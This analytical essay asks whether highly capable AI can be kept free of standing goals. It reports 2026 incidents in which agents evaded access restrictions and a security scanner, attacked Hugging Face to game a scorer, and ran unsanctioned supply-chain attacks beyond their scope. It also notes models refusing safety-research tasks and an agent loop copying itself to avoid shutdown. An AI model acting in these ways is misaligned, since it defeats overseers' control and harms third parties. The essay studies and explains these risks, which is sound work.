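The best examples of high ability without action in the world come from mathematics. In May 2026, OpenAI announced that an internal model had disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, which concerns how many pairs of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. In August it published *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*. According to OpenAI, each advance solved or made substantial progress on a long-standing problem. The results came from an internal version of the model it later released as GPT-6 Astra. In a statement quoted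 in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems* on the blog thezvi, OpenAI said that finding all ten solutions cost roughly $2,000 at its prices for an earlier model. People then wrote up the arguments with the model's help.

Experts who read the nearly 250-page paper were less impressed by its originality. Scientific American reported that two of the most exciting results used ideas from recent work without properly citing it. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) recorded that in September OpenAI used another unreleased model to produce a claimed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid motion with a million-dollar prize.

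Such work can also be hard to check. In February, OpenAI ran an internal model on ten research problems set by mathematicians, and in *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) it wrote that correctness was hard to establish without expert review. Readers also can't tell from a correct proof how the model found it. An agent might have worked for days, trying approaches and keeping notes, or the model might have written the argument in one long answer.

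Either way, these models did outstanding intellectual work and then handed it over. They fit Ngo's expectation that an AI could become superb at proving theorems without goals about the outside world. Yudkowsky had also ranked pure mathematics as the least dangerous kind of hard problem. But a model that has finished a proof has little left to do, and the people who chose the problem decide what happens to the answer. These results show that a mathematician can get a proof without an agent acting on the world for her. They don't show how the same models would behave with different tasks and more ways to act, though this is known for at least one of them.

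### An hour spent getting round a restriction

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) is about the same model that disproved the Erdős conjecture. OpenAI designed it to work by itself for very long periods. Earlier models usually stopped and went back to the user when they met a restriction, but this one often kept trying, and some of its attempts led outside the environment meant to contain it.

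In one test, the model had to find a faster way to train a small language model. Its instructions were to post the results only to Slack, a messaging service, but entrants to the public benchmark were supposed to post theirs on the website GitHub. The model found a good method, then spent an hour looking for a way past the restrictions on outside access and posted the result publicly. Earlier models had given up on posting publicly.

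The model's persistence here was limited to its task, but it was mistaken about what the task was. It had two conflicting instructions and followed the wrong one, and OpenAI's account doesn't show it pursuing any further aim once the result was public. In another case, the model tried to obtain other systems' private solutions to the problem it was working on. When a security scanner blocked it, it disguised what the scanner was looking for. It told the user it was doing this, which a system with a secret aim would have had a reason to hide.

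OpenAI paused access and looked for causes. One was that its models became worse at remembering instructions during long runs. Training the model to remember them kept its behaviour acceptable for longer, which suggests that developers could repair part of the problem without making the model less persistent. In the several weeks after it restored access, the company saw no serious attempts to get round its safeguards. But it had also added a monitor that could interrupt the model's work, so the training may not account for all of the improvement.

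### What the agents at Hugging Face were after

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing on security tasks attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Two staff members of METR, which evaluates AI systems, and a colleague from Redwood Research then spent six days at OpenAI studying the attack. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from one another found a way to communicate. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of the agents joined the attack.

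Each agent's task was to break into a particular program using a particular weakness. The test's creators estimate that 30 to 40 per cent of the programs can't be broken into that way. Agents with impossible tasks began looking for a way to deceive the automatic scorer. METR concluded that these agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked, and less to steal the answers. They already had a way to produce answers, but they believed the scorer would also check how they had reached them. They spent days trying to defeat this check, which OpenAI had never switched on.

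An agent that looks for a way to cheat on an impossible task resembles the one that borrowed a login to start its simulation. It also resembles o1 in the 2024 security exercise, but acted on a much larger scale. Each system tried to get past an obstacle to a passing score, although the agents in July never found a general way to deceive the scorer during the period METR studied. Their reasoning shows that they recognised the attack as outside their assigned tasks, so misunderstanding the rules doesn't explain it.

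But some agents took part in experiments that were likely to make them fail their own tasks, because the results would help others cheat. This is hard to explain as persistence on an assigned task or pursuit of a high score. The sacrifice was often small, though, because other agents recruited those that had little budget left or already looked likely to fail. One researcher also pointed out that the agents had been trained to cooperate with other agents in certain cases. They may have taken requests from other agents as instructions. Imitation could also have contributed, since pretraining text is full of people who join forces against a common obstacle.

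It is unclear whether the agents' efforts amount to a standing goal. Researchers at OpenAI told METR that the models involved had been creating unauthorised message boards since at least May. A tendency that recurs in different jobs is more than persistence on a single job, but it could be a habit rather than a standing goal if sharing information had helped the models in training. METR wasn't asked to find out whether the behaviour was part of a wider pattern, or whether the agents would have done something more harmful in other circumstances.

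The group's project also continued after some agents' runs had ended. Agents set up ways for information to reach the others after their own runs were over, and new agents took over unfinished work from the message board. A lasting aim can therefore exist in a shared record even if each agent stops for good at the end of its task, and testing the agents one at a time would not reveal it.

Greater ability alone is a weaker explanation here. About 95 per cent of the agents came from a research model that OpenAI called "highly persistent", and nearly all the rest came from GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes the research model as comparable in scale to Sol. This suggests a difference in training, although models of the same size can differ greatly in ability. The percentages are also hard to interpret without knowing how many agents of each kind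 OpenAI had started. Both models were running with reduced safeguards.

METR had to rely on Sol to read most of the transcripts, and warns that it may have missed errors or even deception in Sol's analysis. OpenAI also set the scope of the investigation and could remove confidential information from the report. According to The Decoder, METR says a fuller inquiry would need, among other things, to be able to rerun the models in similar situations and, ideally, retrain them without particular parts of their data. OpenAI has since deactivated the research model and restricted access to it.

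### Astra and Sol in opposite orders

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, had its own incident that month. In 10 of 122 runs of a security challenge, an agent took unsanctioned action against real people or organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions and Sol took the other two. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reports that the actions all came from "a few connected behaviors", so they are not 19 independent pieces of evidence. Willison quotes a passage from AISI's technical paper in which the institute was uncertain how far the model recognised that it was dealing with real people.

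AISI then tested GPT-6 Astra in a simulation, where such actions could do no harm. The most serious was a *supply-chain attack*, which plants harmful code in software that other people rely on. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026), Astra completed one against targets outside its task in 29.2 per cent of runs, Sol in 6.3 per cent and the older GPT-5.5 in none. Astra still carried out such attacks occasionally after AISI rewrote the instructions to make clear that only the listed local systems were within scope.

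These figures count completed attacks, so the apparent rise in drive with ability could reflect higher success rates. If both newer models had attempted an attack in 40 per cent of runs, and Astra had succeeded in 73 per cent of its attempts and Sol in 16 per cent, the results would have been almost the same. GPT-5.5 might have tried and failed. Ability probably does not explain everything, because Help Net Security quotes AISI as finding that Astra engaged in a range of unsanctioned attack activities, including creating false identities, at a higher rate. To separate ability from drive, a tester would need to count how often each model starts an attack that all the models are equally able to complete.

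For the test, AISI had switched off the filters that normally block this kind of activity. Punto Informatico's *GPT-6 Astra può eseguire attacchi supply chain* adds that Astra proposed the attack after receiving a summary of earlier failed attempts, which may have prompted it to try something more drastic. It often asked for permission first, which Sol and GPT-5.5 never did. An automatic reply told it to use its best judgement, and it sometimes treated this as approval even when it had noted in its reasoning that probably nobody had read the request. AISI says the main limitation is that Astra may have behaved differently because it had noticed signs of a simulation.

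In all of this, Astra was still trying to finish an assigned challenge. If it had a standing goal, we would expect it to use its access for something unrelated to the challenge, and the published results describe no such use. Its requests for permission suggest that a clear refusal might have stopped it in some runs. But the attacks that followed the rewritten instructions show that it sometimes persisted beyond the task.

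OpenAI's tests ranked the two models in the opposite order. In a simulation of more than 54,000 of the company's internal programming tasks, Astra received roughly half as many flags as Sol for the more serious kinds of misaligned behaviour. OpenAI also reports that Astra is better at staying within its authorised scope. Both results could be correct, because the programming tasks were ordinary work, while AISI's challenge offered a tempting way to succeed by breaking the rules. OpenAI was assessing its own product, and it acknowledges that a model's awareness of being tested limits what its evaluations can show. Still, if drive simply rose with ability, the more capable model should have done worse on both tests.

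OpenAI later suspended the launch of the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra. Punto Informatico links the decision to concern that existing safeguards might not be enough for future models. The suspension suggests that OpenAI took the problem seriously, but it doesn't show how the new model had behaved, so it can't help distinguish persistence within a task from a standing goal.

### A break-in that took days

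A December 2026 test shows how persistent AI systems have become on assigned tasks. AISI built a simulated company network with strong defences and no deliberate way in. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra and its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, reached their assigned target in every run they completed, while Sol always failed. A typical successful run took GPT-6 Astra 42.6 hours and GPT-6.2 Astra 15.4 hours.

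AISI gave the models an objective but no advice on how to reach it. The models formed hypotheses, designed experiments to test them and built their own tools. Yudkowsky and Soares said this kind of work would need a system that keeps returning to its target, and the result supports the link between long tasks and task-bound persistence. The simulated company had no security staff to respond, and a network configuration mistake gave the models a better starting position than AISI had intended, but they still worked on one problem for many hours.

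We shouldn't measure drive by hours of effort. GPT-6.2 Astra needed much less time than its predecessor, but it may have been no less persistent and made fewer mistakes. AISI had also asked the models to break into the network. If a tester had withdrawn the task after ten hours, the models' response would have been better evidence of their drive than their success was.

### Looking for sabotage that nobody requested

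A more direct way to look for standing goals is to give a model ordinary work and watch for an aim of its own. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly and colleagues (2026) had four models act as programming assistants at an AI company and asked them to help with safety research. A model with a standing goal of protecting itself or its successors from human control would have had a reason to damage the work. The researchers varied the purpose of the research, how much freedom the model had and whether another model was about to replace it. None of the models could reliably distinguish the simulated work from records of real use, so it is less likely that they behaved well only because they recognised a test.

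The team found no confirmed case of sabotage, which is evidence against one kind of standing goal in those models, though a test of this size could have missed a rare or carefully hidden tendency. Two of the four, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and an early version of Claude Opus 4.5, frequently refused to take part in safety-related tasks. Repeated refusal across tasks is also a lasting tendency, but it led these models to do less than people had asked, and they refused openly. The models also predate GPT-6 Astra and the research model behind the Hugging Face attack, so we can't infer from this result whether the longer training of those systems left them with goals of their own.

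## What separation would and would not do for risk

Suppose developers found a reliable way to train models without standing goals and used it to build a highly capable designer with no drive to act. How much safer this made people would depend on what share of the danger comes from systems that pursue goals, and on whether people kept the designer free of goals.

### Carlsmith's six claims

In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith breaks the argument for catastrophe into six claims about the years up to 2070. Each supposes that the earlier ones are true:

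1. It will become possible and affordable to build systems with advanced capability, agentic planning and strategic awareness.
2. People will have strong incentives to build and use them.
3. It will be much harder to build such systems that never seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that sometimes would but still look attractive to use.
4. Some systems in use will seek power in ways that do great damage, perhaps more than a trillion dollars' worth in total.
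5. This will grow until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power.
6. That loss will be an existential catastrophe, meaning that it will destroy humanity's long-term potential.

Carlsmith put the chance of all this at about 5 per cent in April 2021 and raised it to more than 10 per cent in May 2022.

A system has *advanced capability* if it outperforms the best humans at tasks that bring real power, such as science, engineering or persuasion. It does *agentic planning* if it uses a model of the world to make and carry out plans for achieving objectives. It has *strategic awareness* if that model represents fairly accurately what would happen if the system gained or kept power over people.

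The perfect designer has advanced capability. But Carlsmith doesn't count a system as an agentic planner if it merely generates plans, as a language model might when somebody asks it for an excellent business plan. It would have to choose its outputs to promote its own objectives. For the designer, then, the argument stops at the first claim. The claims about unintended power-seeking need both of the other properties, because a system must have an aim that power would serve and be able to see that it would. The fifth claim is about how far that power-seeking would go, so it needs them too. Only the sixth would be unaffected, since it concerns how bad the loss of power would be, whatever caused it.

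Agentic planning, as Carlsmith uses the term, does not require a drive to act in the world. A system that can only answer questions may qualify, and so does AlphaGo, which plans in order to win at Go. AlphaGo is no threat because it models only the game. Carlsmith's argument for risk would therefore not apply to a system if its developer removed its objectives, as Bengio proposes, or its knowledge of people and power, as Drexler proposes. Carlsmith observes that the second option is hard to combine with training on large amounts of internet text.

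Blocking the argument would matter a great deal, because harm from a system that doesn't seek power is easier to contain. Carlsmith notes that nuclear contamination is hard to clean up but doesn't actively resist cleanup. Similarly, if a badly designed pump floods a building, the company can switch the pump off, and the AI that designed it won't interfere.

However, the incentives in the second claim would remain. Carlsmith thinks the best reason to expect systems with all three properties is that they would be useful. If other systems turned out to do the same work equally well, he would find this "a substantial source of comfort".

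### Who has a use for power?

Carlsmith connects goals to power through instrumental convergence, the idea that very different goals make some of the same intermediate aims useful. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's list of these aims includes staying in existence, keeping one's goals unchanged, becoming more intelligent, and acquiring better technology and more resources. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* repeats the computer scientist Stuart Russell's example of a robot whose only goal is to fetch coffee, which would still have a reason to survive because it can't fetch coffee if it's dead.

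In a small example, OpenAI trained two teams of AI agents to play hide-and-seek in a simulated space with movable blocks and ramps. The hiders earned reward only for staying out of sight, and the seekers only for seeing them. Both teams still learned to take control of the objects, and the hiders locked the ramps away before the seekers could use them.

Alexander Turner and colleagues proved a more general result, which *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) summarises. In many kinds of environment, the best strategy for a randomly chosen reward tends to lead to situations with more power, by which they roughly mean more options. For example, a system might be able to let its operators shut it down, which leads to one outcome, or stay on and choose among three others. If it ranks the four outcomes at random, its favourite will be one of those three 75 per cent of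 the time, so it will usually stay on.

This calculation assumes that the system ranks the outcomes. A system with no preference among them has no reason to resist being switched off, so the argument for instrumental convergence does not apply to it.

Most AIs that are useful for design would still pursue something, though. Even a program that searches for an efficient impeller steers towards a result, and more computing time would help it. Like Byrnes's nanobot planner, it needs something to keep it from seizing other people's computers.

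### Useful to have, but worth pursuing?

Even an AI with goals might not seek power. In *Instrumental Divergence*, the philosopher Dmitri Gallow argues that power can be useful to an agent even when it would be irrational for the agent to pursue it. Being a billionaire might help him achieve his aims, but he is unlikely to try to become one, because he might fail and the money isn't worth the time to him. Similarly, an AI that only wants to deliver a quart of milk as soon as possible would be irrational to gather resources first, since that would delay the delivery.

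Gallow imagines a superintelligent agent whose desires are drawn at random from all possible desires, and uses decision theory to work out which choices it would tend to make. He finds a bias towards choices that leave less to chance, preserve the agent's desires, or give it more choices later, but no such bias towards survival, self-improvement, technology or resources. *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* challenges the bias towards preserving desires, arguing that an agent can be rational about means without preserving its goals.

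Thorstad (2026) adds in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* that catastrophe requires agents to pursue power to an extreme degree. Most people want money, but few would rob a bank even if they could get away with it, because they also care about other people and the law. Thorstad argues that the main defences of instrumental convergence don't show that AI would lack such competing concerns. Russell has described a superintelligent AI that is told to cure cancer quickly and gives everyone tumours to test drugs on them. When Thorstad asked the language model GPT-4o whether it would do this, it refused and gave sensible moral reasons.

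A chatbot's answer about an imaginary case is weak evidence of what an agent would do in the middle of a long task. The agents that attacked Hugging Face also recognised that the attack was outside their assigned tasks.

Carlsmith agrees that most people wouldn't devote their lives to starting a billion-dollar company, but thinks most would cross the street to pick up a billion-dollar cheque. If an AI could get power that easily, many goals might make it worth getting. Gallow replies to similar arguments that a cost is something an agent doesn't want, so we can't assume that costs are low for a superintelligence without assuming something about its desires. That is a fair point about costs, but Gallow's billionaire example also involves the chance of failure, which generally falls as an agent becomes more capable, whatever it wants.

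*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) finds some truth in the claim that power is a convergent goal. According to the paper, the claim may predict little about an agent whose final goals we don't know, but it should predict more about agents with a good chance of near-absolute power. If so, removing an AI's goals would matter most in the most capable systems.

### Harmful requests and honest mistakes

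A designer with no preferences about the world has no reason of its own to refuse a request for a chemical weapon. Aguirre (2025), in *Keep the Future Human*, points out that a rich person with bad intentions could already hire chemists to design one. But that person would have to find them and persuade them to do something plainly illegal and wrong. An obedient AI would supply the chemists' skill without needing to be persuaded.

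Developers can train a model to refuse harmful requests without giving it a standing goal. Aguirre expects improvements on current methods to work fairly well while developers control access to the model, but warns that people can probably remove the safeguards from a model anyone may modify. He would therefore restrict which models developers can release publicly. He also suggests stricter rules for an expert AI in virology, even if it is narrow and passive.

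Some methods of separation could make misuse harder to notice. Drexler would restart his specialist AIs after every job so that they carry nothing from one to the next. A person could then ask for a pump, a nozzle and a timer in separate jobs, and the AI could not see that together they make a device for spreading poison. The company running the AI would have to keep its own records and look for such patterns.

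Separation also would not stop a tool from misleading people by accident. Gwern cites the AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong's point that a tool's summary of its plan might leave out a drawback that matters to people, or present the plan in the most attractive light. This could happen without any motive, if the tool had learned to write short summaries that readers like.

Suppose one design in a thousand has a dangerous flaw, and reviewers catch 99 per cent of the flawed designs. If the AI produces a million designs a year, a thousand will have such a flaw and ten will get past the reviewers. If the reviewers come to trust the AI and catch only half, 500 will get past them. Gwern expects people to check a tool's answers less as they use and trust it more.

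He also describes how the human role shrank in "advanced chess", in which people play with the help of a program. At first, grandmasters chose most of the moves and used the program to check for blunders. From around 2007, players increasingly won because their opponents made mistakes, such as clicking on the wrong square, that the winner's program could exploit. Players could learn this quickly because every game ended with a result. A company that stops reviewing its bridge designs carefully might not learn for decades whether the review had been useful.

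Mistakes by a designer without a drive to act would be less dangerous than sabotage in one way, because the designer wouldn't choose them to work together or to get past reviewers. But thousands of companies might use the same designer and get the same mistake.

### Plans that are dangerous whoever carries them out

Yudkowsky argues that a system that only produces text is still not isolated from the world, because every output has effects once somebody reads it. People want an output from a very capable AI precisely because they expect it to have large effects. A plan to eliminate a disease would work through laboratories, markets and governments that nobody fully understands. A plan that would cause a disaster would do so whether a person or a machine carried it out.

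A related argument among AI safety researchers concerns only the plans. We can imagine a list of all possible plans for curing cancer, ranked by how likely they are to work. A cure would take money, laboratories and computers, so most of the plans near the top would begin by gathering a lot of them. It takes few words to describe a plan that gathers resources by any effective means, but many more to describe everything people would object to along the way. Most of the top plans would therefore do something objectionable, such as the one in which everybody gets a tumour. A planner that returned any plan likely to work would probably return one of these, even if it had no goals.

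But we can't predict which plan a particular planner will return by counting all the possible ones. A planner trained on human writing would start from the kinds of plan people make, which usually don't involve giving everyone tumours. The person asking can also set limits, such as a budget of £50,000 and no experiments without consent. She will forget some, but the planner may be able to supply many of those from what it has learned about people.

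The argument also depends on what the plan is for. A good plan for making tea involves gathering few resources, while a good plan for taking over a country involves gathering many. People who use the argument to show that a plan for curing cancer would be dangerous need to explain why it would be more like the plan for taking over a country than the plan for making tea.

### Reading a plan before using it

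Reviewers can reject a bad plan before anyone uses it, and they need no special knowledge to reject the tumour plan. A written plan stays the same while they study it, so they can show it to several experts, simulate parts of it and ask another AI to look for possible harm. If the planner has no drive to act, reviewers also don't have to worry that it wrote the plan to get past them.

If good plans are rare, a reviewer could have too much to read. If each plan takes ten hours to review and one in a hundred is acceptable, she needs about 1,000 hours, or half a working year, to find one. If only one in a million is acceptable, she needs about 10 million hours, or 5,000 working years. She can find one much faster by telling the planner which of two plans is better and asking for more like it. But this works only if she can recognise the better plan, and it could teach the planner to write plans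 that merely look better to her.

Plans for very hard aims might be too difficult for her to judge. *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin* predicts that a general AI capable of science and engineering would vastly outperform human intelligence as soon as people could build it, or very soon after. One step in such a system's plan could be to run a program that no reviewer understands. Even a plan made of familiar steps can go wrong because of how other people respond to it.

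In *AGI Ruin*, from MIRI (formerly the Singularity Institute), Yudkowsky says that although any of the technical difficulties he discusses might be solvable with a hundred years and unlimited retries, he worries that people will not get those retries. Inspection is therefore most useful for plans that people can try a little at a time, such as testing a new pump on one hospital ward before buying a hundred.

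### Four steps from planner to agent

A planner doesn't have to change at all to become part of an agent. Somebody only needs to write a short program that does the following:

1. Send the planner a goal and a record of everything that has happened so far, and ask for the best next action.
2. Carry out that action.
3. Add the result to the record.
4. Go back to step 1.

The goal is in the program and the memory is in the record, so the planner still needs neither of its own. Yet the whole system has a drive to act, and if nobody adds an instruction that ends the loop, the system has something very close to a standing goal.

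Instrumental convergence then applies to the whole system. Suppose the goal is to keep a hospital's pumps running. The planner may output a plan in which the program copies itself to a second computer in case somebody switches off the first. The planner has no wish to survive, but that plan may be the correct answer to the question it received.

Anyone with access to the program that runs a loop like this can read its goal and change it, which is one advantage over an AI with a hidden goal. The programmer can also limit the loop to certain actions or make it stop after twenty rounds. But companies already build coding agents by putting language models in such loops, and then train the models on the results. A model that began as a pure planner might therefore acquire a drive of its own, which would remain even if somebody later removed the loop.

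Carlsmith gives an example of an agent that tries to increase a company's earnings but is made from several systems that don't individually have that goal. One generates business plans, another predicts how much each plan would earn, a third predicts whether a panel of human judges would consider it legal and ethical, and a fourth divides the chosen plan into tasks. People could take over one of these jobs, such as judging whether a plan is ethical, but Carlsmith notes that this might make no difference if their part doesn't meaningfully constrain what the whole system does.

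### Would a tool recommend becoming an agent?

Armstrong has argued that a tool's own advice might lead people to build an agent. He imagines asking a tool for the best plan to achieve some goal with the resources its owner controls. Those resources include the tool itself, which may be more capable than anything else the owner has. For almost any goal, then, the best plan might be to turn the tool into an agent with that goal. This plan becomes better as the tool becomes more capable.

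This might not be obvious from the plan. A complicated plan could turn the tool into an agent as a side effect, or copy the tool's software into an agent somebody else is designing. It could also have people consult the tool constantly and always follow its advice.

Armstrong's argument shows that a search for effective plans may find one in which the tool becomes an agent. His conclusion that a tool can be "motivated" to become an agent without a hint of agency goes slightly further than this. A tool with no drive would have no reason to disguise the plan, and its owner could read it and reject it. The danger is greater when a plan would make the tool an agent without stating this, because the owner might approve it without noticing.

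The argument also applies much more to plans than to designs of objects. If the company asks for drawings of a pump, and the AI scores them only by how the pump would perform, "make me an agent" isn't a possible answer. But it may well be a good answer if the company asks how to double its profits, and the company may also think of it without the AI's help.

### The price of a review

Gwern argues that competition will push companies in this direction anyway. He bases this on *Amdahl's law*, which gives the overall gain from speeding up one part of a process:

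overall speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

Here p is the share of the total time that the part originally took, and s is how many times faster it becomes. Suppose a design takes five hours to draw and five hours to review, and an AI makes the drawing 100 times faster. Then p is 0.5 and s is 100, so the overall speed-up is 1 / (0.5 + 0.005), or about 2. If the company also drops the review, the whole job takes three minutes instead of ten hours, which is 200 times faster.

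| Arrangement | Drawing | Average review | Overall speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineers do both | 5 hours | 5 hours | 1 |
| AI draws, engineers review everything | 3 minutes | 5 hours | about 2 |
| AI draws, engineers review with better tools | 3 minutes | 1 hour | about 9.5 |
| AI draws, engineers review one design in ten | 3 minutes | 30 minutes | about 18 |
| AI draws, nobody reviews | 3 minutes | none | 200 |

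As the AI gets better at drawing, review takes up a larger share of the company's time. A company that would never have dropped review to save half its time may reconsider when review takes 99 per cent of it. But there are many options between full review and none, and the company could make review much faster before dropping it altogether.

The figure of 200 also leaves out the rest of the project. As with the day-long seal tests, a few hours of an engineer's time matter little if the workshop then needs weeks to build the pump. The company could also employ ten reviewers and get ten times as many designs, although each would still take five hours to review. The pressure is strongest where the product is software, because there may be nothing to build after the review.

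Review can also fade without anyone deciding to drop it. Gwern writes that the US drone programme grew so fast that the Air Force struggled to hire and keep enough pilots. He saw signs that operational pressures were slowly turning the pilots into rubber stamps.

A company that considers the cost of mistakes has a good reason to keep its reviewers. Suppose a review costs £300 in wages, one design in a hundred has a fault that would cost the company £100,000, and the reviewer would catch it. She saves the company £1,000 per design on average, well above her wages. If the AI improves until only one design in a thousand has such a fault, she saves £100 per design and the company loses money by paying her.

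But the fault might also do £1 million of damage to other people. At one fault in a thousand designs, this adds £1,000 to the average benefit of a review. The company will count that sum only if it expects to pay for the damage, so the law can determine whether review makes commercial sense.

### Aguirre's proposal

Aguirre's larger plan would use liability in this way. He considers AI most dangerous when it combines high autonomy, generality and intelligence. The developer of such a system would be strictly liable for harm, meaning without proof of fault, and in some cases individuals could face criminal charges. Developers who could show that their systems lacked one of the three would face only ordinary liability. Such systems include a self-driving car, which is autonomous but narrow, and a very capable general system that hardly acts independently.

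Governments would also limit how much computation anyone may use to train or run an AI. Aguirre thinks they could enforce this because only a few companies make the specialised chips. The chips could require regular permission to keep running, so a regulator could stop a system by withholding that permission. At least the United States and China would have to agree not to build superintelligence, since a developer can avoid a ban in one country by moving to another.

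Within these limits, people would still build powerful tools and combine them in systems they can monitor. Aguirre argues that nuclear physics doesn't need an AI nuclear physicist, because it already has human ones who could use better tools. He concedes that some cures would take longer, which would seriously harm people who are ill now. But he points out that people could still build autonomous systems later, once they knew how to do it safely, whereas they might not be able to reverse a loss of control.

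The seal tests support Aguirre's view that people with good tools could do much of the work, at least where an engineer has time to run each test. His plan would become harder to maintain over time. He cites a study which found that the computation needed to recognise images at a given level of performance fell by a factor of 2.5 a year. If other abilities followed the same trend, governments would have to cut the limit to about a hundredth of its original level within five years to keep the same abilities out of reach. Since Aguirre wrote, developers have also trained systems that can work alone for days, so governments might now have to restrict existing systems as well as prevent new ones.

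Autonomy may be the hardest of Aguirre's three properties to regulate. He admits that it might be difficult to build a very general and capable AI that nobody could easily make autonomous. He suggests training systems with limited planning ability, or systems that answer questions but avoid those about what to do. Without such limits, a passive system would stay passive only as long as everyone with access to it chose not to write the four-step program. A regulator could inspect how one company runs its model, but would have far less chance of checking every copy once the company had published the weights.
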